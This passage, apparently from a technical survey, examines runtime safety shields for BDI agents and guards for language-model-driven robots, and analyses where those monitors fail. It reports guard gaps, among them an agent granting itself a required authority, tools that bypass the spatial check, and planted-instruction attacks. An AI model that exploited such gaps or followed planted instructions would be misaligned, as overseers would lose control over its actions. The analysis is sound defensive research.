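|---|---|---|
| `!check(wp1)` | no violation | The rover scans the barrel at waypoint 1 |
| `go(wp2, R2)` | no violation, `R2` has no value yet | The rover drives to waypoint 2 and measures high radiation |
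| `-rad(high)` | no violation | Nothing changes, because the agent has no such belief |
| `+rad(high)` | violation | The step does not run and the plan fails |
| Undo | | The rover drives back to waypoint 1 |
| Retry `!inspect_site` | first plan excluded | The second plan starts |
| Second plan | | The rover scans the barrel at waypoint 1 again, drives through waypoint 4 and scans the barrel at waypoint 3 |

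The shield did not prevent the exposure at waypoint 2, because the agent gets the reading only on arrival. The shield blocked the belief update after the rover arrived, which prevented the rover from driving on to waypoint 3 by that route. The rover still had to leave waypoint 2, and if the radiation is equally strong on both sides, turning back exposes it as much as driving on would have.

To prevent the exposure, the formula would have to forbid the action `go(wp2, R2)` itself, which the interpreter checks before the motors start. This works only if something is known about the radiation in advance.

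Blocking the belief also means that the agent keeps no lasting record of the radiation, because `+rad(high)` never ran. The list of tried plans belongs to one intention, and the agent still believes `fast`. When the operator orders the next inspection, the agent starts a new intention with an empty list, chooses the first plan and drives into the radiation again. The handwritten recovery plan in the earlier version avoided this by deleting `fast`. With the shield, the developer would need to store the radiation's location under a different name that the formula does not forbid, and test for it in the context condition.

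Ferrando and Cardoso annotate only the first plan, so their example specifies no shield for the second route. If the developer annotates both plans, the result depends on where the radiation is:

| High radiation at | Waypoints in order | Visits to high radiation | Barrel at waypoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1 | scanned |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | scanned |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 4, 3, 4, 1 | 2 | not scanned |
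| 2 and 4 | 1, 2, 1, 4, 1 | 2 | not scanned |

The third row is the worst for a rover whose mission is to find leaks. A leaking barrel at waypoint 3 can cause the high reading. The shield then turns the rover back just before the scan, undoes the whole route, and sends it to the same barrel by the other route, where the same thing happens. The rover enters the contaminated area twice and never inspects the leaking barrel. Without an annotation on the second plan, it would at least scan the barrel on its second visit.

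The developer could reduce the damage by making the journey to waypoint 3 a subgoal with its own two plans and shielding only those plans. The interpreter would then not have to repeat the scan at waypoint 1. The formula would also have to permit high readings at the destination, since a rover that looks for leaks must be able to approach one.

### Which events the formula covers

The formula G(+rad(low)) requires every event in the trace to be the addition of the belief `rad(low)`. But the first event after the shield starts is the subgoal `!check(wp1)`, so the formula, read literally, is immediately false and the rover can't take a single step.

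The example works only if the monitor ignores all goals, actions and belief deletions. The trace then contains only the readings that the plan adds, and the formula requires each to be low. A developer can avoid this filter by stating what must not happen: G (not +*rad*(*high*)). Every event except +*rad*(*high*) satisfies this formula. Ferrando and Cardoso use the negative form in *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields* for an appointment that must not clash with a blocked time.

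The two versions differ if the sensor can return a third value. A reading of "unknown" violates the positive version, even with the filter, but satisfies the negative one. The positive version is safer for a radiation sensor that may fail, although a broken sensor would then make every route unacceptable.

The shield also monitors only events from its own intention. Jason agents often receive sensor data as perceptions, which arrive independently of any plan. If the rover's radiation level arrived that way, the reading would not enter the shield's trace, so the plan would continue. The example works because the plan takes the reading from `go` and adds the belief itself.

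### A second shield for the barrel

Ferrando and Cardoso add another shield to the sub-plan that inspects a barrel. Its purpose is to detect disagreement between the radiation sensor and the visual inspection. High radiation should go with a leak, and low radiation with an intact barrel:

(+*rad*(*low*) U *scan_barrel*(_, *ok*)) or (+*rad*(*high*) U *scan_barrel*(_, *leakage*))

The underscore stands for any waypoint. While the sub-plan runs, both shields are active, and each step has to satisfy both formulas.

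In the current program, the second shield can never detect a disagreement. The plan stores the radiation reading before it calls `!check(wp3)`, and the new shield starts with an empty trace, so its trace doesn't include the reading. The first event relevant to the formula is the scan. A result of "ok" immediately satisfies the first half of the formula, and "leakage" satisfies the second.

Moving the measurement into the sub-plan would correct this, as the traces show:

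| Trace of the second shield | Do the sensors agree? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| scan finds no leak (high reading came before the shield) | no | satisfied |
| high reading, scan finds no leak | no | violated |
| low reading, scan finds a leak | no | violated |
| high reading, scan finds a leak | yes | satisfied |

Even then, the check comes too late to block anything, because the result is available only after the scan. The program would have to report the result as a separate event before the shield could evaluate it. The last row cannot occur in a plan with the first shield, because that shield rejects the high reading before the scan begins.

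A retry would not help much either, because `!check` has only one plan. After a disagreement, the shield excludes that plan and the subgoal fails. A developer who wants a second check has to write another plan, such as one that scans the barrel from the other side.

### Steps that the agent cannot undo

The agent can undo a belief change automatically by deleting what it added or restoring what it deleted. For actions, the developer supplies a list of opposites, but an action's opposite can depend on the situation. Driving to waypoint 1 reverses `go(wp2, R2)` only because the rover started there, so the agent also has to store where each drive began.

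Belief changes can also be hard to undo. The step `-rad(high)` changed nothing at waypoint 2 because the agent did not have that belief. A literal undo would add `rad(high)`, the event the shield had just blocked. Ferrando and Cardoso name the drive as the only step to undo in this example, so an implementation has to record what each step changed and skip any that changed nothing.

Some actions have no opposite, so the agent cannot undo them. Ferrando and Cardoso accept this and say the only side effect is that the agent has fewer ways to continue, or none, which makes the retry less likely to succeed. That is too optimistic for a robot. Suppose the short route includes a ledge that the rover can drive down but not up. After the high reading, it cannot return to waypoint 1. If the agent skips the undo and starts the second plan, the rover sets off for waypoint 4 from a contaminated area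 below the ledge, although the developer wrote that plan for a start at waypoint 1. The shield checks radiation readings and would not detect the wrong starting point. The new plan may succeed, fail or cause a different kind of harm.

Database researchers faced this problem when they had to reverse transactions whose results other users had already used. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes a range of solutions, from a traditional undo to transactions written for one application. Even the rover's return trip is only a partial undo, because it restores the position but not the battery charge, the time or the radiation dose. In *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2007) attach a clean-up method to each plan. The developer has to write more, but can design a clean-up that suits the whole plan, such as "leave the area by the nearest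 exit".

Another option is to require a person's approval before the agent takes an irreversible step. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents that use software tools, describes these approval gates as practical where the stakes are high, but notes that they raise costs and slow the system down. A rover inspecting a few barrels could wait for an operator, but it should not wait if it has to leave a contaminated area.

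The undo can also fail. If a wheel jams on the way back from waypoint 2, the interpreter looks for a plan that handles the failed recovery. If there is none, it discards the whole intention under Bordini and Hübner's rules. The rover would then stand in high radiation with no intention to leave. This is a good reason to write at least one recovery plan by hand, even for an agent with shields.

Long actions cause a related problem. The shield checks `go` before it starts and the radiation reading after it ends, but checks nothing during the drive. If the radiation rises halfway to waypoint 2, the rover still drives to the waypoint before the shield can react. Dennis and Fisher point out that an action with a duration can fail in two ways, one of which requires the agent to abort it. A shield that reacted during the drive would have to abort `go` in this way, and the undo would have to start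 from wherever the rover stopped.

In Ferrando and Cardoso's later work, a shield suspends an intention instead of failing it. They monitor only beliefs and goals because, they explain, the effects of actions are often irreversible, unpredictable and domain-specific.

### What the checks cost

Ferrando and Cardoso measured the prototype without a physical robot, using stub actions that stand in for real ones but move nothing. Their tests cover the instrumentation and the detection of violations, but not the undo or the retry.

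Instrumenting about 1,000 plans took less than half a second, and the time grew in proportion to the number of plans. Instrumentation happens before the agent starts, so it does not slow the mission.

To measure overhead at run time, the researchers compared a plan without a shield to the same plan with half or all of its steps checked. They describe the overhead as not negligible, but it grew only linearly with the number of steps, because a monitor needs constant time for each event. Running several shielded plans in parallel, with 50 steps each, gave a similar result.

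Nested plans were the slowest, because every active shield has to check every step. With *n* nested plans of *k* steps each and a shield on every plan, the steps of the outermost plan need one check each and those of the innermost need *n*. The total is

*k* · (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *k* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

Ten nested plans with 50 steps each therefore need 2,750 checks, compared with 500 for ten parallel plans of the same length. Ferrando and Cardoso consider a shield at every level unlikely in practice. The prototype uses a single component to handle all of an agent's shields, and they expect nested shields to run faster if each shield has its own component.

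On a real rover, an intervention could easily take more time than the checks. Suppose each half of the short route is 10 metres, each half of the long route is 15 metres, and the rover drives at half a metre per second. Without a shield, it reaches waypoint 3 after 40 seconds. With high radiation at waypoint 2, the shielded rover drives 10 metres out, 10 metres back and 30 metres by the long route, which takes 100 seconds. It also has to scan the first barrel again. If the rover had the radiation data before it left, it would take the long route from the start and arrive after 60 seconds.

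## Recovery shields for BDI agents: suspend and resume

Undoing a plan and starting another wastes time if the obstacle would soon have gone away. Suppose the rover is at waypoint 2 and another robot blocks the way to waypoint 3. Turning back and taking the long route adds 60 seconds, so waiting is faster if the other robot leaves within a minute.

In their 2025 paper on recovery shields, Ferrando and Cardoso added the option to suspend an intention that violates its shield's formula, instead of failing it. The interpreter can later resume the intention from the same step. If the violation came from outside the intention, the interpreter also generates a recovery shield, a second formula that specifies what must happen before the intention may resume.

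### What the new shields monitor

The 2023 shield recorded only events from its own intention, so it would miss a message from another agent. In the new version, the interpreter adds each event, whichever plan or agent caused it, to the traces of all shields, including those on suspended intentions.

Because actions are often hard to reverse, the traces now contain only beliefs and goals. These have obvious opposites, so the interpreter can derive the recovery condition automatically. However, a shield can no longer forbid `go(wp2, R2)` before the motors start. A developer who needs that rule has to wrap the action in a subgoal, such as `!drive(wp2)`, and forbid the subgoal.

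The wider traces also affect formulas with the operator X. One of the paper's examples, G (+*b* → X +*c*), requires the addition of belief *b* to be followed immediately by the addition of belief *c*. The plan adds *b*, and another agent supplies *c*. If the plan is about to adopt a subgoal after adding *b*, the shield suspends it before the subgoal can enter the trace and violate the formula, and the plan resumes when *c* arrives. But if an unrelated message arrives between *b* and *c*, that message becomes the next event and permanently violates the formula. In an agent that receives many messages, the monitor would have to ignore events that the formula does not mention.

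### Reversing every event since the violation

When an outside event violates the formula *φ*, the interpreter builds the recovery condition *ψ* from the shield's trace *σ*₁ … *σ*ₙ. It finds the smallest *j* for which *σ*₁ … *σ*ⱼ violates *φ*, and then requires the opposite of every event from there on:

*ψ* = gen(*σ*ⱼ) and gen(*σ*ⱼ₊₁) and … and gen(*σ*ₙ)

| Event in the trace | Required for recovery |
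|---|---|
| Belief added, +*b* | F (−*b*) |
| Belief removed, −*b* | F (+*b*) |
| Goal adopted, +!*g* | F (−!*g*) |
| Goal deleted, −!*g* | F (+!*g*) |

The recovery shield starts with an empty trace. Once that trace satisfies *ψ*, the interpreter resumes the intention and appends the new events to the old traces of the intention's safety shields. Ferrando and Cardoso append these events so that the safety shields can detect any further violation that occurred during the suspension.

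In their example, a plan adds the belief *b* and must adopt the goal *g* at the next event. Before it can, other agents cause the events +*c* and −*d*. The event +*c* violates the formula, so *ψ* is F (−*c*) and F (+*d*). Once −*c* and +*d* have both happened, the plan resumes and adopts *g*.

The condition can be too strict because it covers every event after the violation, including harmless ones. If another plan adopts the goal `!recharge` in the meantime, *ψ* requires the event −!*recharge*. Jason generates that event when a goal fails, not when it succeeds, so a successful recharge would leave the intention suspended.

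It can also be too weak. In the example, the events −*c*, +*c*, +*d* satisfy *ψ* because each required event has occurred once, so the plan resumes even though the agent believes *c* again.

Ferrando and Cardoso concede that a suitable condition may not exist and that the generated one may contain unnecessary parts. They claim that whenever *ψ* holds, the trace satisfies the original property again, but they omit the proof for lack of space.

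### Booking a dentist

The paper's case study has three software agents: a user, the user's assistant and a dentist. It runs on JaCaMo, a platform that combines Jason with a programmable environment. In simplified form, the assistant's plan is:

```
@shield("G(not +blocked(T))")
+!book(T) : free(T) <-
    .send(dentist, achieve, booking(T));
    .wait({+confirmed});
    .print("Booked").
```

The formula forbids the user from blocking the chosen time while the plan is running. The user first requests an appointment at 15:00, then decides to go to the cinema, and later decides not to go.

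| Time | Event | Intended effect on the booking plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | User requests 15:00 | Sends the request to the dentist and waits |
| 1 s | User blocks 15:00 | Suspended, with the recovery condition F (−*blocked*(15)) |
| 6 s | User unblocks 15:00 | Resumes |
| Afterwards | Plan has the dentist's confirmation | Reports success |

The suspension comes too late to affect the appointment. The assistant sends its request at the start, and the dentist's program, which is not suspended, confirms it one second after receiving it, at about the time the user blocks 15:00. By then, the shield can delay only the message that reports success. If the user had gone to the cinema after all, the dentist would still be expecting them, and the assistant would never have reported the booking. If the plan first reserved the time and confirmed it in a second message, the shield could delay the confirmation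 instead.

The formal rules do not work well for this example either. They record an event only when the interpreter selects a plan for it, and the assistant's printed program has no plan for `+blocked(15)`. They also suspend an intention only in response to a goal-deletion event, and the booking plan has no subgoals that could fail. The prototype instead checks every command in the plan, as the 2023 version did. A separate component (an artifact) receives the relevant events and runs the monitors.

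### Does unblocking restore the property?

In standard LTL, removing the belief does not undo the violation, because a safety property that has been violated stays violated. The removal adds an event to the trace but does not delete +*blocked*(15). The claim about recovery is therefore false for safety properties, which are the ones safety shields are meant to enforce.

The old trace comes back with the intention, so the rules lead to the following sequence at the plan's next check:

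1. The trace is +!*book*(15), +*blocked*(15), −*blocked*(15). It still violates the formula, and the interpreter suspends the intention again.
2. The first violation is still the second event, so the new recovery condition reverses the second and third events: F (−*blocked*(15)) and F (+*blocked*(15)).
3. The new recovery shield has an empty trace, so the earlier unblocking does not count. The user would have to block 15:00 again and unblock it again.
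4. When the user has done so, the intention resumes with an even longer trace that still violates the formula, and the process repeats.

The dentist's confirmation can make this worse if it arrives after the user blocks the time but before the interpreter suspends the plan. It is then one of the events to reverse, so the plan can resume only after the dentist withdraws the confirmation.

The paper's instrumentation code has the same problem. Before each command, the plan calls the artifact and suspends itself if the verdict is negative. When the artifact resumes it, the plan repeats the check for the same command. A monitor that still holds the old trace would return the same negative verdict, and the plan would suspend again. The booking can finish as Ferrando and Cardoso describe only if the artifact resets the monitor or ignores the old violation. They do not give the artifact's code or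 mention a reset.

### A weaker meaning of "safe again"

The original formula is a poor match for suspension because it forbids something the shield cannot prevent. The shield has no control over the user's calendar, only over whether the booking plan takes another step. A formula about those steps would be

G (*step* → not *time_blocked*),

where *step* is true whenever the plan executes a step, and *time_blocked* is true for as long as the assistant believes that 15:00 is blocked. Blocking the time does not violate this formula. The shield can enforce it by holding the plan until the time is free, provided that it checks the belief immediately before each step. "Safe again" then means that the next step is acceptable in the present state, even though the time was blocked earlier.

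Another option keeps more of the existing mechanism. The formula G (+*blocked*(15) → F (−*blocked*(15))) requires the user to eventually unblock the time after every blocking. With provisional verdicts, it changes from "violated so far" back to "satisfied so far":

| Event | G (not +*blocked*(15)) | G (+*blocked*(15) → F (−*blocked*(15))) | G (*step* → not *time_blocked*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User requests 15:00 | satisfied so far | satisfied so far | satisfied so far |
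| User blocks 15:00 | violated | violated so far | satisfied so far |
| User unblocks 15:00 | violated | satisfied so far | satisfied so far |
| Plan takes its next step | violated | satisfied so far | satisfied so far |

With the middle formula, the interpreter could suspend the plan while the verdict is negative and resume it when the verdict changes. It could keep the whole trace and would not need a recovery shield.

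To keep the first formula, a developer can restart its monitor with an empty trace when the intention resumes. The interpreter must then also check that the assistant does not currently believe `blocked(15)`, because a new monitor reacts only to new additions and would not detect an existing block.

None of these changes help if the harm comes from a past event that cannot be undone. Ferrando and Cardoso also describe a blood glucose test at 10:00 that requires fasting, with a shield that forbids the agent from booking breakfast. Once the patient has eaten, no change to the agent's beliefs or goals restores the fast. The test needs a new date, so the agent should drop the intention and choose another plan. Changing beliefs or goals cannot lower a rover's accumulated radiation dose either.

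### When the wait does not end

A suspended intention satisfies its shield's safety rule by doing nothing, so the rule never requires the agent to stop waiting. If the user never unblocks 15:00, the booking stays suspended. A monitor checking that the intention eventually resumes would never report a violation either, because eventual resumption is a liveness property.

Suspending a plan can prevent recovery. Suppose the rover's inspection plan has the new kind of shield, with the formula G (not +*rad*(*high*)). At waypoint 2 the plan tries to store a high reading, and the shield suspends it. New readings come only from the action `go`, which is part of the suspended plan, so the rover stays in the radiation. If anything resumes the plan, it only checks the old reading again. The earlier shield would have sent the rover back to waypoint 1. Suspension makes sense only if the robot can safely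 stay where it is and something other than the suspended plan can end the violation.

Two agents can also wait for each other. For example, rover A may be at the only charger and need to leave through a narrow corridor, while rover B is in that corridor heading for the charger.

- B tells A that the corridor is occupied. A's shield suspends its plan to leave until B reports that the corridor is free.
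- A tells B that the charger is occupied. B's shield suspends its plan to recharge until A reports that the charger is free.
- Each report would come from a plan that is now suspended, so neither arrives.

Both shields work as specified, but neither rover's trace alone shows that the rovers are waiting for each other. Ferrando and Cardoso leave shields shared by several agents to future work, along with combining traces and coordinating recovery. A shared shield could compare what the two rovers are waiting for and order one to back out.

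A simpler fallback is a time limit, after which the intention fails and the agent tries another plan. For the rover whose route to waypoint 3 is blocked, 60 seconds is a good limit because the detour adds 60 seconds. If the other robot leaves before the limit, the rover loses only the time it waited. Otherwise it loses 120 seconds, twice as much as if it had taken the detour at once. The rover doesn't need to forecast how long the blockage will last, and it never loses more than twice the time it would have lost with the better choice. Rovers A and B should have different limits, or both could retreat at the same moment, try again and block each other again.

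### Agents that cannot afford to wait

When a drone's mission is suspended, another intention must start quickly to make the drone hover, return or land, because suspension alone does not keep it in the air. *Enhanced agent-oriented programming for robot teams* (Silvestre, Becker and colleagues, 2025) uses firefighting drones whose missions can be suspended, resumed or interrupted.

*An expedited BDI agent architecture* (Becker, Silvestre and colleagues, 2025) addresses how quickly an agent reacts. Ferrando and Cardoso describe the architecture as letting an agent temporarily switch to a different mode of reasoning in a critical situation, so that it can start a fail-safe behaviour quickly. They class it with the approaches that still require the developer to write the recovery behaviour.

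The ordinary Jason cycle handles one event at a time. If 50 events are waiting and each cycle takes 10 milliseconds, an urgent event at the end of the queue waits half a second. The new shields add work to each cycle because every recorded event must update every shield in the agent, not just those on one intention. Ferrando and Cardoso report no measurements of this overhead.

The two mechanisms could complement each other. For a drone in sudden smoke, an expedited reaction would start the retreat, and a recovery shield would then determine when the drone may resume its mission. A recovery shield alone would be too slow and passive to handle the retreat, since it can only wait.

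### Events that never reach the monitor

Ferrando and Cardoso assume that the agent observes every event its shields need. This assumption is common in the field, and the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) describe classical monitoring as having a single observer with complete observation. If the message that blocks 15:00 is lost, the assistant carries on with the booking, and if the message that unblocks it is lost, the intention stays suspended and the assistant waits indefinitely.

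An ordinary LTL monitor treats a missing fact as false. Ferrando and Malvone show the consequences in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, using a simulated rover in a nuclear facility. One property allows the rover to return to base for decontamination only if there is gamma radiation. In their example, gamma radiation is present and the rover returns, but the monitor can't distinguish gamma from alpha and beta radiation. An ordinary monitor therefore assumes there is no gamma radiation and reports a violation. A shield that acted on this verdict could suspend the rover's return and keep it in the radiation.

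Their monitor instead records each fact as known true, known false or unknown. It builds one automaton for traces that can still satisfy the formula, one for traces that can still violate it, and one for traces that can still leave it undefined. Combining them gives six verdicts:

| Verdict | What remains possible |
|---|---|
| Satisfied | Only satisfaction |
| Violated | Only violation |
| Undefined | Neither satisfaction nor violation |
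| Unknown, cannot be violated | Satisfaction or undefined |
| Unknown, cannot be satisfied | Violation or undefined |
| Unknown | All three |

For the rover's return, the verdict is "unknown, cannot be satisfied". Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever their monitor returns "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with complete information would return the same verdict. A shield could therefore act on a definite violation and respond to the other verdicts by collecting more information. For another property, where the monitor cannot tell a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, they suggest taking another picture.

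They also propose monitors that choose which facts to observe within a limited budget, such as the energy available for sensors, and monitors that change this choice during the run. However, their work focuses on analysing complete traces after a run, whereas a shield needs its verdict before the next step. The method also marks facts within an event as unknown, so it does not cover lost messages, which leave no event to mark. The assistant would have to check the user's calendar from time to time instead of relying on messages alone.

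Knowledge of how the surroundings behave can fill some of these gaps. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) describes a monitor that combines uncertain observations with a timed model of the system. In its experiments, the model's assumptions led to earlier verdicts and allowed the monitor to check properties that involve unobservable events. For example, if robots always cross the corridor within 30 seconds, a monitor could conclude after 30 seconds that the corridor is free, even if the message confirming this was lost. If the other robot had broken down halfway, that conclusion would be wrong, and the shield would let the rover drive into an occupied corridor.

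## Rules enforced on robots whose plans come from language models

A shield for a BDI agent relies on a fixed plan library, which developers can annotate and check in advance. A robot that plans with a large language model has no such library. The model generates each step from an instruction, camera images and the results of earlier steps, so nobody can inspect its plans beforehand.

The operator often cannot change the model either. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that vendors supply these models and update them on their own schedule. The operator does control the interface between the model and the equipment, so the guard goes there.

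### Turning a proposal into an event

A monitor cannot evaluate a formula on a sentence such as "I'll water the plant now", so the planner has to express each step as a structured call with a function name and arguments.

The simplest guards check one action at a time. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules with a trigger, a check and an enforcement. One rule is triggered by the action "pour", checks whether the target is missing from a list of things that may get wet, and enforces "stop" if it is, so the robot can pour water into a houseplant but not onto a laptop. Other rules can ask the user or make the model reconsider.

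*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks a robot's whole plan. RoboGuard represents each pairing of a robot function with a place or object on the robot's map as a proposition, such as `goto(region_1)`, so the plan becomes a finite trace. A second language model takes the map and general rules, such as "do not harm humans", and writes LTL formulas for the present surroundings. This model never receives the user's messages, which protects it from malicious instructions. An automaton then checks the plan against the formulas, and if the plan violates them, RoboGuard substitutes one that satisfies them.

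The system in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) also checks the arm's reach and possible collisions before any motion, because a well-formed call can still be impossible for the robot to carry out.

Kekatos and colleagues translate each call into an event with a time, an actor, a type, a tool, its arguments and a set of labels. One call can make several facts true at once, and these must share one timestamp. If the translator sent them to the monitor one by one, the monitor would count each as a separate step, which would distort the time limits. The ROS 2 node that Ogma generated in 2022 had a similar timing problem.

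### Three monitors and one verdict

Kekatos and colleagues simulated three kinds of agent. One organises the evacuation of wounded people, one plans supply convoys, and a civil one handles personal data. The agents propose and order tool calls but do not steer vehicles, so the study tests a planner's decisions and not a robot's movements. Three monitors check every call:

- The spatial monitor checks where aircraft may land and where records may go. In one example, a landing site must be out of reach of any threat within 4 km. A site 3 km away breaks the rule, but one at 2.5 km is acceptable because terrain shields it.
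- The temporal monitor checks order and deadlines. A flight needs a clearance and a launch authority, and an urgent casualty must leave within an hour.
- The text monitor looks for official markings and compares free-text notes with a fixed list of words.

Some rules need all three monitors. For example, an aircraft with a protective medical marking must not carry military supplies across the front line. The marking may have been applied several steps earlier, and the supplies may appear only in a note on the cargo list. Crossing the line is lawful in itself, so the spatial monitor does not report a violation and only activates the rule that the other two monitors check.

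Each monitor returns one of four verdicts, and the guard takes the worst:

satisfied < presumably satisfied < presumably violated < violated

A "presumably" verdict rests on the word list, not on a definite fact. Unlike a "violated so far" verdict in LTL monitoring, it cannot change with later events, because all the rules here concern the past or present. The operator decides whether a presumed violation blocks the call or goes to a person for review. The guard tests each call on a copy of the simulated world and executes it only if the verdict permits.

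For each of the two mission agents, the researchers wrote nine sequences of calls that lead to a forbidden outcome and nine harmless ones. The results were the same for both:

| Guard | Forbidden outcomes reached | Harmless sequences blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Any one monitor | 78% | 0% |
| Best pair of monitors | 33% | 0% |
| All three, blocking definite violations | 11% | 0% |
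| All three, also blocking presumed violations | 0% | 0% |
| Rules for single calls, in the style of AgentSpec | 67% | 33% |

Nine sequences are too few to establish an error rate, since zero errors in nine is compatible with a true rate of up to 30 per cent. The researchers therefore generated 400 random variations per mission type. The full guard again made no errors, which puts the upper limit for the rate of missed violations at 1.8 per cent. But the variations come from seven patterns that the researchers designed, and a cargo note that uses words outside the list would still get past the text monitor.

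Later tests of the guard found two gaps. Three tools could store a record without passing through the spatial check, and the agent could grant itself the authority a rule required. The researchers routed all such tools through the check and made the guard accept only authorities granted by someone other than the agent. A correct formula does not protect against either gap, just as a ROSMonitoring filter does not cover a node missing from its configuration file.

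### Agreement with MonPoly and time per event

To check the temporal monitor, Kekatos and colleagues gave the same rules and traces to MonPoly, an independent tool for first-order temporal logic with time limits. Both monitors reported violations at the same six of the 32 time points in the 18 evacuation traces. Another tool, DejaVu, found five. It missed a late departure because the version they used cannot measure elapsed time.

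The agreement is good evidence that the temporal monitor evaluates its formulas correctly. It does not show that the formulas express the right policy, and no independent tool checked the spatial and text monitors. MonPoly ran on recorded traces, not inside the guard.

Checking an evacuation event with all three monitors took 5.2 microseconds on average, and 99 per cent of checks took no more than 13.3 microseconds. These times exclude the language model's computing time.

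### What the planner did after a block

In the largest test, a scripted planner replaced the language model so that only the guard differed between runs. The planner tried to get a casualty's record to a medical facility as fast as possible and had no information about the release rules. After a spatial refusal, it tried the next facility. After a temporal refusal, it requested the missing authority and tried again.

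| Over 400 missions | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach a forbidden state | 77% | 0% |
| Missions that deliver the record | 100% | 85% |

The guard refused at least one call in 308 missions. Of these, 248 (80.5 per cent) still ended in a permitted delivery, usually after two extra calls and one extra round of planning. The planner abandoned the other 60, in which it could reach no permitted facility. Since the planner recovered whenever it could, the 80.5 per cent mainly reflects how often the researchers' scenarios contained a permitted alternative. A language model might misread the refusal or give up earlier.

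The only test with a real language model used a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, in 12 missions per condition. When the input contained a planted instruction, the agent reached the forbidden state in 6 of 12 missions without the guard and in none with it. When the input contained no planted instruction, it reached that state in 1 of 12 missions without the guard and in none with it. The guard refused more calls in these ordinary missions, an average of 4.6 per mission compared with 2.4 when an instruction was planted. Kekatos and colleagues do not report how many of the 12 missions the model completed, so how those refusals affected mission completion is unknown.

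### Checks before, during and after a robot's action

A robot also needs supervision after the guard has approved a step, since the surroundings can change while the robot moves. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guard that operates throughout a task. The language model can request only skills that the developer declared in advance. Each skill has a machine-readable description of its inputs, preconditions, permissions, risk level, reversibility and permitted surroundings. The skill for grasping an object, for example, requires the object to be visible and the arm to be ready, and its reverse action is to release the object and retract.

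1. The admission check accepts, rejects or postpones the request, or refers it to a person.
2. The policy check examines the details and can allow, modify, deny or refer the request. Near people, for example, it might permit a grasp only with less force and speed.
3. A watcher follows the execution and can pause or stop it.
4. After a failure, a recovery manager can retry a limited number of times, run a recovery skill, return to an earlier safe state, switch to a safer mode, ask for a new plan or hand control to a person.

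In 1,000 simulated trials, the first two checks stopped 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions and rejected no authorised ones. Recovery succeeded in 90.7 per cent of cases, compared with 33.4 per cent without the guard. Returning to an earlier state worked only 53.3 per cent of the time, partly because some skills cannot be reversed.

The watcher detected 61.3 per cent of the violations during execution, and the robot carried on unsafely after 22.2 per cent of violations, down from 100 per cent. These figures are weak evidence about real sensors, because the simulation decides at random whether the watcher detects a violation, with a probability the researchers set for each type of surroundings. The average setting was 60 per cent, close to the measured result. At the highest setting, detection rose to 96.4 per cent, but Qin and colleagues do not report how many false alarms that would cause.

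The monitor detected people coming too close in only 24.8 per cent of cases. It checks for this only in environments declared as shared with people, one of the four types tested, so it misses people who walk into any other area.

### Unsafe plans stopped and harmless tasks completed

AgentSpec and RoboGuard were both tested on unsafe and harmless robot tasks:

| Guard and test | Unsafe tasks carried out, without → with guard | Harmless tasks completed, without → with guard |
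|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household tasks | 0–79%, depending on the hazard → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% |
| RoboGuard, simulation | 92.3% → 2.3% | 100% → 100% |
| RoboGuard, wheeled robot | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

AgentSpec's rules stopped the robot from completing about 7 per cent of the harmless tasks it would otherwise have finished. RoboGuard stopped none, but its evaluation included only ten harmless tasks, such as finding objects and inspecting ordinary areas. Its figures for unsafe behaviour come from deliberate attacks. When attackers also had access to the guard's internal state, 5.2 per cent of attacks in simulation succeeded.

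*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, shows that current models still need such guards. It tests six models that control robot arms. The guard uses a fast decision model and camera images to score the safety of the task, of each action, and of each release or pouring movement. If an action scores too low, the planner must propose another. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra caused or risked harm in 11.2 per cent of runs without the guard and in none with it. The share of runs that ended safely and successfully, including justified refusals, rose from 79.0 to 80.8 per cent. On a physical arm, harm fell from 15.4 per cent to zero, but in only 13 runs.

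With the two GPT models that the researchers timed, tasks took 1.66 per cent longer when the guard was running. An earlier version that used a general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needs ten or more checks. Evaluating a formula takes microseconds, so most of the checking time is spent judging the scene.

### A hot drink and a child

Whether an action is dangerous often depends on facts that the instruction leaves out. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) gives the example of an arm that may carry a dry sponge over a laptop but not a full cup of water. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, a robot moves a pan and is later told to hand it to a person. The second instruction is dangerous only because the pan is being heated.

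Suppose a home robot is told to take a cup of tea to someone on the sofa, and a child is playing on the floor in between. A developer could write the rule

G (*carrying_hot* → not *child_near_path*).

The rule permits an empty cup near the child and hot tea in an empty room. It can still fail to protect the child in three ways:

| Source of the error | What goes wrong | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
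| Rule | The developer wrote "above a child" instead of "near a child" | A different formula |
| Translation | The model calls `move(mug2, sofa)`, and the translator has not recorded that `mug2` contains hot tea | Keeping track of each cup's contents |
| Perceived scene | The child is behind an armchair, out of the camera's view | Another viewpoint, or a slower approach |

In each case the monitor correctly reports no violation and the robot sets off. If the rule were right in 98 per cent of dangerous situations, the translation in 95 per cent and the perceived scene in 90 per cent, and their errors were independent, the guard would catch only 84 per cent of those situations. A faster or formally verified monitor would not improve that figure. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) likewise says that its guarantees hold only relative to the judgements the guard receives.

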